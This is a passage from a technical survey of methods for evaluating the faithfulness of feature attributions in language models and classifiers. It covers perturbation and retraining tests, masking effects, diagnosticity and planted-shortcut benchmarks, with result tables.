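They used three versions of $F$. The entailment version asks whether the new text entails $y_T$. The similarity version takes the highest cosine between $y_T$ and any sentence of the new text. The third doesn't regenerate anything: it re-scores $y_T$ and places the result on a scale from 0, its log-likelihood without any prompt, to 1, its log-likelihood with the full prompt. In the experiments, models wrote biographies from lists of facts, with instructions to use nothing else. The table gives the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

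| Method that selected the sentences | Entailment | Similarity | Re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, from generated texts | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, asked to judge | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Gemma-2-9B, asked to judge | 0.083 | −0.015 | −0.056 |
| Llama itself, asked to judge | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Matching words in prompt and output | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
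| Mistral-7B, asked to judge | 0.050 | −0.010 | −0.064 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Word matching ranks sixth of eight methods when judged by entailment, but first by a wide margin when the evaluator removes the chosen facts and re-scores the sentence. After the removal, the sentence kept only 0.197 of the log-likelihood that the prompt had given it. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard and warn that re-scoring is circular for methods that use the model's probabilities. Circularity can't explain the success of word matching, though, because word matching doesn't use the model at all. A model told to write only from the listed facts will often copy their wording, so the facts that share words with a sentence may really be the ones it came from.

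Removing the same facts still left an entailment score of 0.542. Rezaee and colleagues explain high scores of this kind by the model's memory, which lets it write a plausible biography without the missing facts. If the prompt still contains a famous footballer's name, the model may well supply the birthplace from memory. In that case the sentence about the birthplace was unnecessary, although the model may have relied on it when it was there. The sentence is a redundant cue because the model's weights also store the birthplace, and perturbing the prompt cannot remove that copy. Evaluators could reduce the problem by using invented people, or by changing the facts so that they contradict the model's memory.

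The entailment formula may also be partly responsible. The judging model assigns scores to three verdicts, entailment, contradiction and neutral, and Rezaee and colleagues drop the neutral one:

$$F = \frac{e^{z_{\text{ent}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ent}}} + e^{z_{\text{con}}}}$$

Suppose the new text doesn't mention the birthplace, and the judge gives neutral a score of 5, entailment −1 and contradiction −3. The probability of entailment would be 0.002 if all three verdicts were included, but it is 0.88 when neutral is left out. A text that no longer states the fact can therefore score almost as high as one that does.

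The results for attention methods suggest that this happened. Rezaee and colleagues keep every sentence with a score above zero, and attention weights are practically never zero, so these methods probably selected the whole list of facts, leaving nothing after removal. Yet both attention methods have a comprehensiveness of 0.859 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.572 for ESCI, so the output sentences seemed to survive better without any facts than without only the facts ESCI selected. Memory alone would not make a model more accurate with less information.

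Selecting sentences by sign also makes the methods keep different amounts of text, which is the problem Huang and Chan found in the soft measures. With a sound version of $F$, a method that selected the entire prompt would get the best possible gap. A method that selects a single sentence will tend to get a negative gap even if it chooses well, because one sentence supports less of the output than all the others together. The random scores were sparse by design, which probably explains much of their negative result. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of sentences.

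Regeneration also needs a control for the variation between texts generated from the same prompt. If texts from the unperturbed prompt have an average similarity of 0.80 to each other, a similarity of 0.78 after a deletion is no evidence that the deleted words mattered. Rezaee and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, and the averages for a whole dataset varied by about 0.01 or less, but a single prompt would need many more samples.

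### Testing the quantity that the attribution explains

Nguyen's rule is that a test should measure the score the attribution explains, perturb only the features that can receive credit, and keep fixed whatever the attribution held fixed. To test an attribution of a whole text to its prompt, the evaluator should therefore perturb the prompt and re-score the original text. By this rule, regenerating the text tests a different claim, about what the model would write from the perturbed prompt.

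The exact score matters more than one might expect. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same answer tokens and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Shared tokens in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

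The correlation of 0.47 comes from the path that integrated gradients follows. Plain gradients would give identical rankings for probability and log-probability, so the size of this disagreement reflects integrated gradients more than attribution in general. The rankings for the logit differ from those for the other two scores under plain gradients as well.

Nguyen also shows why an axiom can't replace a test. Under the completeness axiom, the scores from integrated gradients should add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks. The selection can change suddenly along the path from the baseline to the input, and gradients don't capture these jumps. With 200 steps along the path, the median error in the total was 47% of the difference in output. When Nguyen used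 the real input's selection at every step, the error fell to 17%.

The rankings did well in perturbation tests even though the attributions failed completeness. They beat random orders on 91% of the target tokens for deletion and 78% for insertion, and the size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with the result (−0.26 and −0.22). Rejecting the attributions for breaking the axiom would therefore have meant discarding useful rankings. But random orders are easy to beat. The tests perturbed 12 positions, which could include the prefix, so an attribution could win many comparisons just by ranking the last few words before the target near the top.

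These figures all come from one attribution method and 120 short questions, out of 3,610 in the dataset. The prefix's share of 29% probably depends on the answer's length, since an answer of at most 16 tokens has little prefix to credit, while a model that reasons for two thousand tokens before answering has much more. The contract also doesn't specify which attribution a user needs. The developer with the faulty summary might want to know what in the document led to the invented fact, or whether the model would still have invented it without a certain passage. Re-scoring can test an answer to the first question, but the second requires the model to write the summary again.

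## Do altered inputs still show how the model normally behaves?

Deleting "Japan" from the story about the flight leaves a sentence that breaks off in the middle, which is an off-distribution input. The probability of "Tokyo" may then fall because the model no longer has the country's name, or only because the text is damaged. Every perturbation test has this ambiguity, and soft perturbations create inputs that no text could produce.

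In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network that classified 76.68% of the original photographs correctly got only 0.5% of the altered ones right, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

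### Retraining on the altered inputs

Their remedy, called remove and retrain (ROAR), alters the training data in the same way as the test data. The evaluator computes an attribution for every image in both sets, replaces the highest-scored 10% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The evaluator repeats this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. If the attribution is good, removing the pixels it scores highest should lower the new network's accuracy more than removing random pixels does.

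Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 input features, of which only four carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all twelve were gone.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work when tested on the original network, but after retraining they did no better than random removal and often worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a gradient map, did far better than random.

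However, the retrained network isn't the one that produced the attributions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. A result where accuracy doesn't drop is harder to interpret. Suppose a review classifier relies on "great" and ignores "loved". If the evaluator removes "great" from every review, a new classifier can learn to use "loved" and stay accurate, which makes a correct attribution for the old classifier look wrong. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats retraining scores as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, whereas a test without retraining measures one particular model.

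In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted the test to text and tried to account for redundant words. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain the model, compute new attributions with the retrained model, and mask another 10%. If the retrained model now relies on a redundant word such as "loved", a faithful method should rank that word first, so the next step masks it. On a dataset of long, highly redundant medical records, plain gradients beat random masking only when the attributions were recomputed after each retraining. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no attribution method was consistently the best.

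Recomputing the attributions changes what the test measures, though. A user normally sees one list of scores for one model, but the recursive test uses a series of lists for a series of models, so it evaluates the attribution method more than the user's list.

Retraining can also give the new model clues that the original never had. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels. In an extreme case, an attribution method might always rank the first word highest in positive reviews and the last word highest in negative ones. If the top-ranked word is masked, the retrained model could classify every review correctly from the position of the mask alone.

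The shape of the removed region matters too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Networks retrained on images missing random pixels were 71.0% accurate, while those retrained on images missing one random rectangle of the same area were 28.2% accurate. Neither method used information about a network, so an attribution that happens to highlight compact regions can score well whether or not it is faithful.

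Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the retraining score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different kind of smoothing improved it in 74. A better score therefore does not prove that an attribution contains more information about the model. These experiments covered only images, but a similar bias could arise with text, because masking a whole phrase may destroy more information than masking the same number of scattered words.

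The method also requires too much compute for most language models. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks in all. It is feasible to fine-tune a small classifier many times, but not to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch for every attribution method and removal level.

### What the damage adds to a score

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, by Hase, Xie and Bansal, disputes part of the case for retraining. They argue that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt that the output changed because the evaluator replaced some features and this model responds that way to the replacement. Asking how it would have responded if such inputs had been normal is asking about another model with different training data.

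Hase and colleagues have a different objection to off-distribution inputs, which is that people misread the resulting scores. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. But the training data doesn't determine how a model responds to inputs it never saw, so its output may depend on its random initial weights or on technical settings of the training run. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey something different from what readers think they convey.

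Their example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score "great", the evaluator replaces it with the mask symbol and measures how much the probability of "positive" falls. The classifier never saw a mask during this training. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.98 for "great" after each of two training runs, but 0.90 for the mask after the first run and 0.20 after the second. The score for "great" would be 0.08 after the first run and 0.78 after the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about the word.

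Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in five ways to see which reduced accuracy least. The two best methods were replacing the token with the mask symbol and setting its attention mask to zero, which stops the model from reading it. Deleting the token was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method on RoBERTa, and replacing its vector with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse on BERT.

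These results probably depend on how BERT and RoBERTa were trained. Both were pretrained to fill in masked words, so the mask symbol appeared often in their training inputs. Decoder-only models such as Llama and Gemma are usually trained without one, and for them a mask can be among the worst replacements.

Hase and colleagues also trained the classifiers on altered inputs. For each text in a training batch, they added a copy with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between most replacement methods almost disappeared.

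This training strongly affected sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The table gives sufficiency scores (lower is better) on SNLI, a task where the model judges how two sentences are related. Random search tries many sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score. Anchors looks for a small set of tokens that almost always preserves the prediction.

| Method | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained on altered texts |
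|---|---|---|
| Random search | −0.015 | 0.154 |
| Anchors | 0.119 | 0.310 |
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.271 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.438 | 0.329 |

On the ordinary classifier, random search could find fragments that made the model more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with inputs unlike its training data. The methods also ranked differently on the two classifiers, with Anchors beating LIME on the ordinary one but losing to it on the other. We can't attribute that reversal to damaged inputs alone, because each method was explaining two different models. Still, damaged inputs may affect the ranking of methods as well as their scores.

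### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh keep the model as it is and change the perturbation. Their test masks the words that an attribution ranks highest, and a second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with words that favour a foil. If the top-ranked words are the ones that matter, changing only a few of them should flip the prediction.

They train the editor on ordinary texts with known labels. For each text, they mask a random 5% to 50% of the tokens, add the correct label, and fine-tune the editor to reproduce the original. This teaches the editor to fill gaps with text that fits whatever label it receives.

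The test then has four steps:

1. The model under test classifies a text, and an attribution method scores the tokens by how much they favour the chosen label over the runner-up, which serves as the foil.
2. The evaluator masks the top 10% of the tokens and gives the masked text to the editor, together with the foil.
3. The model classifies the edited text. If its prediction has flipped, the test stops and the score is 10%.
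4. If not, the evaluator masks another 10% and tries again, up to a limit of 50%. A text that never flips also scores 50%.

The final score is the average over 200 texts, and lower is better. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model. They fine-tuned one version for each classification task and used the other, a general instruction-tuned model, without further training. The three editors were Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B.

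To check whether the edited texts looked normal, they measured how improbable each version of Gemma found 200 original texts. They set a threshold that 1% of these originals exceeded and counted an altered text as off-distribution if it was above the threshold. These are the percentages for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with the range over six attribution methods:

| Replacement for the top-ranked tokens | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Fine-tuned Gemma |
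|---|---|---|
| New words from an editor | 0.7–10.9 | 0.4–2.4 |
| Nothing (deletion) | 19.9–83.8 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Attention mask set to zero | 62.6–80.9 | 0–0.1 |
| Mask symbol | 93.3–99.5 | 0–0.5 |
| Symbol for an unknown word | 97.3–100 | 0.6–3.4 |

The two replacements that Hase and colleagues recommended for BERT push most texts off-distribution for the instruction-tuned model, while the editors rarely do. A replacement that suits one kind of model may therefore not suit another.

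The low figures for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring than they look. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them to mean that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to damaged text. But masked texts exceeded the threshold less often than the originals did, which suggests that the model had become a poor judge of normal text. They themselves cite Chen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning erodes the general linguistic knowledge needed to detect such changes. A fine-tuned classifier might thus respond oddly to a masked sentence even when the detector finds nothing wrong with it. (On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, up to 8.8% of altered texts exceeded the fine-tuned model's threshold.)

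They also compared the rankings of attribution methods that each kind of replacement produced. With the fine-tuned model, all the rankings were similar. With the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed well. This supports the claim that damaged inputs distort comparisons, but it doesn't prove that the editors' shared ranking is correct. All three editors learned the same task from the same kind of examples, so they may share biases.

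These are the average percentages of tokens masked with Pythia-1.4B as the editor. "Gradient norm" adds up the absolute values of the gradient for each token. IMDB contains full-length film reviews.

| Attribution method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
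| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On film reviews with the fine-tuned model, gradient norm and occlusion clearly beat random scores, but integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, did not. Their settings may partly explain this, since integrated gradients used only five steps between the baseline and the input. With the instruction-tuned model, the advantages over random scores shrank to a few points. On AG-News, random scores did slightly better than every attribution method with either Pythia editor.

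The results with GPT-J as the editor look better for some methods on AG-News, but the published figures are inconsistent. Random scores supposedly flipped 17% of the instruction-tuned model's predictions after masking 39.2% of the tokens on average. If the other 83% of texts were each counted as 50%, the average would be at least 43%.

The 50% limit on masking makes the scores hard to interpret. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned model and the first editor, predictions flipped in 67.5% of texts with gradient norm and 22.5% with random scores. The texts that flipped needed about 26% masking under both methods. The gap between the scores of 33.5 and 44.6 therefore comes almost entirely from how many predictions flipped, rather than how many words the editor had to change. The limit also reduces a threefold difference in flip rates to an eleven-point difference in scores.

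A more serious weakness is that the editor itself may cause the prediction to change. It is given the target label and can write new evidence into any gap. Suppose a review calls a film "a charming portrait of village life" and the attribution wrongly ranks "village" first. The editor could write "a charming portrait of tedious life", which might flip the prediction even though "village" had contributed nothing to it. When the words to replace were chosen at random, the editor still flipped 22.5% of predictions on SST-2, and 55.5% when GPT-J edited full-length reviews for the instruction-tuned model.

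Comparing each method with random scores corrects for the editor's average strength, but not for an attribution that favours convenient places to insert an adjective or a negation. The test measures how easily new words in a position can change the output, not how much the current word contributes. Gradient norm measures something similar, because it reflects only how sensitive the output is to a token and ignores whether the token supports or opposes the prediction. This similarity may help explain gradient norm's good results on the fine-tuned model.

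Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification, which they list as a limitation, along with the resources needed to edit long texts. With an open vocabulary, the editor would have to rewrite the story about the flight so that the model predicts "Paris", which requires more than matching one of a few familiar labels. A general-purpose model might manage this if prompted, but a stronger editor's success would depend less on the attribution.

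### Averaging over possible replacements

An evaluator can also fill the gaps with plausible words from a masked language model, without aiming for a foil. This usually keeps the text readable, but each new word adds evidence of its own. Replacing "Japan" with "France" removes support for "Tokyo" and adds support for "Paris", so the fall in the probability of "Tokyo" reflects both changes. If the masked language model fills the gap with "Japan" again, the probability does not fall at all.

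One solution is to average over the possible replacements, in proportion to how well each fits the context. Kim and colleagues proposed this for text classifiers in 2020. If $x_{-i}$ is the prompt with the token at position $i$ unknown, and $x_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in that position, the target's probability becomes

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p(v \mid x_{-i})\, p(y \mid x_{i \to v})$$

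Suppose "Japan" has a 20% chance given the context, and the model predicts "Tokyo" with a probability of 0.90 when the country is Japan and about 0.002 when it is any other country. The average is about 0.18, so not knowing the country lowers the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.90 to 0.18. In Case A, deleting the word lowered it only to 0.35, and replacing it with "France" might lower it to 0.001. All three perturbations remove the same word but give different estimates of its importance.

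The attribution score of Shilpika and colleagues uses the same kind of average, but takes the weights from the model that is being explained. A decoder-only model doesn't directly estimate how well a word fits the text on both sides, so they obtain this with Bayes' rule:

$$p(v \mid x_{-i}) = \frac{p(v \mid x_{<i})\, p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, v)}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{V}} p(u \mid x_{<i})\, p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, u)}$$

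A replacement gets a high weight if the model assigns it a high probability after the earlier text and assigns the later text a high probability given the replacement. The weights come only from the model being explained, so the average reflects that model's own probabilities.

The full sum requires running the model once for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 40-token prompt and Llama's 128,256 tokens, that is about 5.1 million runs. Keeping only the most likely replacements would greatly reduce the number of runs. But comprehensiveness removes several words at once, which multiplies the combinations of replacements, so the evaluator would have to sample them. Shilpika and colleagues apply their score to eight models and seven prompts, which is too few to show that averaging gives more faithful results in general.

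Averaging also gives almost no credit to a word that the context makes obvious. If "spite" is missing from "in spite of", the surrounding words almost completely determine it, so its score is close to zero. That score is correct as a measure of the information the word adds to the rest of the prompt, but misleading as a measure of whether the model used the word.

Averaging has little experimental support on longer texts. In the comparison by Hase and colleagues, averaging over replacements generated by BERT was regularly more than ten points less accurate than the best method. In theory, averaging over realistic replacements should make good use of the remaining words, but these replacements were probably not realistic enough, since half or more of the tokens were missing in some conditions. Still, the low accuracy doesn't prove that the filled-in texts were further from the training data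 than the masked ones. A fluent replacement can mislead a classifier by adding false evidence, whereas a mask leaves it with only the remaining words.

### Training the model for the test

If the model learns during training that a mask means "no information here", masking a word no longer produces an unfamiliar input. Retraining tests need a new model for every attribution method, but a model that can handle any pattern of masks only has to be trained once. Vafa and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way, and Hase and colleagues did the same with classifiers.

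Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed it into a full testing procedure. In each training batch, they leave half of the texts intact and mask a random share (0% to 100%) of the tokens in the other half. On 16 classification datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on normal texts. Training took roughly twice as many passes over the data, and on two artificial datasets some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to converge.

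With every token masked, a classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than that, so they were reacting to the masks themselves. Models trained with masks reached the expected level.

Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test that compares the model's internal vectors for a masked text with those for randomly masked validation texts. Testing random masks is not enough, because a faithfulness test masks the words that an attribution ranks highest. In a 40-token prompt, four random masks have a one in 91,390 chance of landing on the four highest-scored tokens. Madsen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the masks that each attribution method would choose. Only models trained with masks passed consistently. They point out that a pass means the test found no sign of a problem, which cannot prove that the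 inputs are normal.

They then measured how much more the model's performance fell when they masked the highest-scored tokens than when they masked random ones. They recomputed the attribution after each step, as in the recursive retraining test. The table gives the average difference in percentage points on SST-2. Signed scores distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, while absolute scores show only the size of the effect.

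| Attribution method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order of masks | 56.4 | – |
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient (Euclidean norm) | – | 12.2 |
| Input × gradient | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Training on masked inputs doesn't remove the advantage of methods that resemble the test. The search at the top of the table even optimises the quantity the test measures. Whether scores are signed or absolute matters more than whether they come from occlusion or integrated gradients. Masking only the supporting words leaves the opposing ones in place, which can push the model towards the wrong label.

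Madsen and colleagues claim that their training makes attributions more faithful and easier to test. They couldn't compare the same attributions on ordinary fine-tuned models because, by their own argument, the test isn't valid there. Their experiments cover only masked language models and classification. For decoder-only models, they suggest masking random input tokens during training while leaving the generation task unchanged, or telling an instruction-tuned model that a marker stands for redacted text. The second option is easy to try on any such model, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the marker as missing information.

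Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built masking into the initial training of Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. They pick a masking rate between 0 and 1, mask each token with that probability, and train the model to restore the originals. Guide Labs argues that masking a prompt token therefore gives the model a familiar input "by construction", as their definition of faithfulness requires.

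The argument is sound for random masks, but masks chosen by an attribution need a separate check, as the work on RoBERTa shows. Even if a model was trained on prompts with masks in every proportion, few of those prompts may have been missing exactly their most informative words.

Training a model for the test can also lower its performance. In its own comparison, Guide Labs reports that its Steerling-8B model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. The comparison covers the whole design, including a layer that routes predictions through named concepts, so the effect of masking alone is unclear.

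If a company deploys a model trained with masks, an evaluator can test the same model that people use, which isn't possible with retraining tests. But if the company deploys an ordinary model, training a copy with masks has the same problem as retraining tests, because the attributions explain the copy rather than the deployed model.

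## Which measure best separates good attributions from bad ones?

Two measures can rank the same attributions in opposite orders. Chan and colleagues used four attribution methods to explain why a classifier labeled a one-line film review positive. The flip fraction ranked LIME's attribution best and occlusion's worst, while sufficiency did the reverse. Researchers therefore have to test the measures themselves to decide which to trust.

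### Diagnosticity

The test that Chan and colleagues propose uses pairs of attributions for the same prediction, in which one attribution is more faithful than the other. Write $u \succ v$ if $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ if the measure $F$ gives $u$ the better score. The diagnosticity of $F$ is the probability that it ranks such a pair correctly:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

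A perfect measure has a diagnosticity of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

Chan and colleagues estimated diagnosticity from pairs of attributions in which one, $u$, is very likely better than the other, $v$, because no one has pairs in which the better attribution is known for certain. They proved that if $u$ is better with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ in every pair, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. For $u$ they used LIME, occlusion, plain gradients or integrated gradients, and for $v$ they gave each token a random score between 0 and 1. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news articles) and two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network (CNN).

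They compared six measures. Four are the flip rate, the flip fraction, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The other two are correlations, which use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The importance correlation removes each token on its own and correlates the tokens' scores with the resulting falls in probability. Monotonicity starts from an empty input, adds the tokens from the lowest-scored to the highest, and correlates each token's score with the probability once that token is in place. These are the averages over the three datasets, with the number of model runs (forward passes) per attribution:

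| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Importance correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Flip fraction | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Flip rate | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the case for them rests more on saving computation than on accuracy. Monotonicity had the highest diagnosticity in three of the six combinations of dataset and classifier, and comprehensiveness had it in the other three. On both classifiers, sufficiency beats monotonicity by only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But correlation measures such as monotonicity need one pass for every input token, or 193 for an average full-length film review, while comprehensiveness needs at most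 five.

The flip rate's 8.1% is far below chance mostly because of ties, not because the measure is systematically wrong. A pair counts as correct only if the real attribution gets a strictly better score than the random one. If removing the top token changes the prediction for both attributions or for neither, they tie and the pair counts as a failure. If each tie counted as half a point instead, the flip rate would score at most 54% on BERT and 55% on the CNN, and less if the random attribution scored better in any pair. It would still come last, because it distinguishes so few attributions.

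Ties may also explain why Zhao and Aletras found diagnosticities below one half for normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency, since limiting scores to between 0 and 1 makes identical scores more likely. Readers can't learn much from a published diagnosticity without knowing the rule for ties.

All these results come from classifiers with a few labels. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for generative models, and the ranking may not hold for them. Sufficiency is the most likely to do worse, because language models can do little with short fragments. The amount of computation also matters more. For a 100-token answer to a 200-token prompt, scoring a separate attribution for each answer token would take 500 passes with comprehensiveness and 20,000 with either correlation.

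### Are real attributions better than random ones?

The calculation assumes that attributions from real methods are nearly always more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues defend this by pointing out that real methods compute their scores from the model's behaviour and random ones don't. But computing scores from the model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

If the assumption fails in some pairs, the scores become hard to interpret. Suppose the random attribution is the better one in 15% of pairs. A perfect measure would then score 85%, so a score of 77% would be close to the best possible. But a measure could also score 77% by rewarding a property that real attributions share and random ones lack, such as a tendency to rank punctuation low. Chan and colleagues' bound allows an error of up to 15 percentage points in this case, which is more than the gap between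 comprehensiveness and the flip fraction.

Telling real attributions from random ones is also easier than comparing two reasonable attributions, which is what measures are usually used for. A measure that can do the first may still be useless for the second. A harder test needs a model for which the correct attribution is known. Chan and colleagues suggest using simple models such as linear regression, much as Nguyen did with logistic regression in 2018.

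### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, get a known answer from an ordinary neural network by planting words in its training data. They take a set of texts with two labels, copy some of them, insert made-up tokens, and set the label of each copy according to a rule. The enlarged dataset is 20% bigger than the original. There are three kinds of rule:

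- **Single token:** the token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Accuracy on new texts that contain planted tokens shows whether a model uses the rule. In the experiments, models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than chance. The planted tokens must therefore decide the label, so a faithful attribution should rank them at the top.

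Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear in the top one or two places. These results are for full-length film reviews, and those for integrated gradients and LIME use settings that worked well. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in sequence.

| Attribution method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
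|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Random scores | – | – | – | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

No method is best everywhere. The gradient norm finds nearly all the planted tokens in BERT but only about half of them in the LSTM when the rule involves two tokens. Small changes in a method's settings can also affect its accuracy. With integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from mask symbols to padding symbols lowered precision for ordered pairs in short reviews from 0.71 to 0.14.

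The results also cast doubt on the assumption that real attributions beat random ones. One method averages the components of a token's gradient, which lets positive and negative components cancel. On the LSTM, this method ranked the single planted token first in a quarter of the reviews, but the token's average rank was 152, compared with 120 for random scores. Random scores would therefore have ranked the token higher in roughly 60% of reviews. Chan and colleagues drew their "more faithful" attributions from six settings, two of which average components in this way. They used different classifiers, so the method's failure rate in their experiments is unknown, but $\varepsilon$ may not be small.

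Bastings and colleagues used planted tokens to test attribution methods, but the same data could test a measure. An evaluator would rank the methods by a measure such as comprehensiveness and check whether the ranking agrees with the one given by precision. Bastings and colleagues assigned the planted labels at random, so in about half of the altered film reviews the planted label matches the review's own sentiment. If "#1" is deleted from a glowing review, the model still predicts "positive" from the remaining text, and comprehensiveness gives a correct attribution a score near zero. They also ran a version in which the planted label always contradicts the original one, which would suit a test of measures better.

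Planted tokens would still make deletion tests look more reliable than they are. Deleting a planted token leaves an ordinary review like those the model saw in training, whereas deleting "Japan" from a story leaves a broken sentence. A measure that passes with planted tokens could still fail on natural text.

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) sought a stronger guarantee by training very small networks to distinguish well-formed strings of an artificial language from slightly corrupted ones without any mistakes. A network can do this perfectly only if it has learned the grammar, so the grammar shows which symbols must depend on each other. They used these networks to test methods that score pairs of tokens instead of single tokens. The methods varied greatly in performance, and success on the artificial languages did not reliably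 predict success on a larger model that judged English sentences. Tests of faithfulness measures probably have the same problem, because the models with a known answer are the ones least like a deployed language model.

### Models with nothing to find

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) tests attribution methods on sequences in which, by design, no token matters. The researchers generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random orderings of punctuation marks, gave them random labels, and fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT to predict the labels. As expected, the models did no better than chance. Over many sequences, an unbiased attribution method should give its top score to each position about equally often.

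On sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method's top-ranked positions were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. For ModernBERT on these sequences, plain gradients scored 0.66 and LIME scored 0.07.

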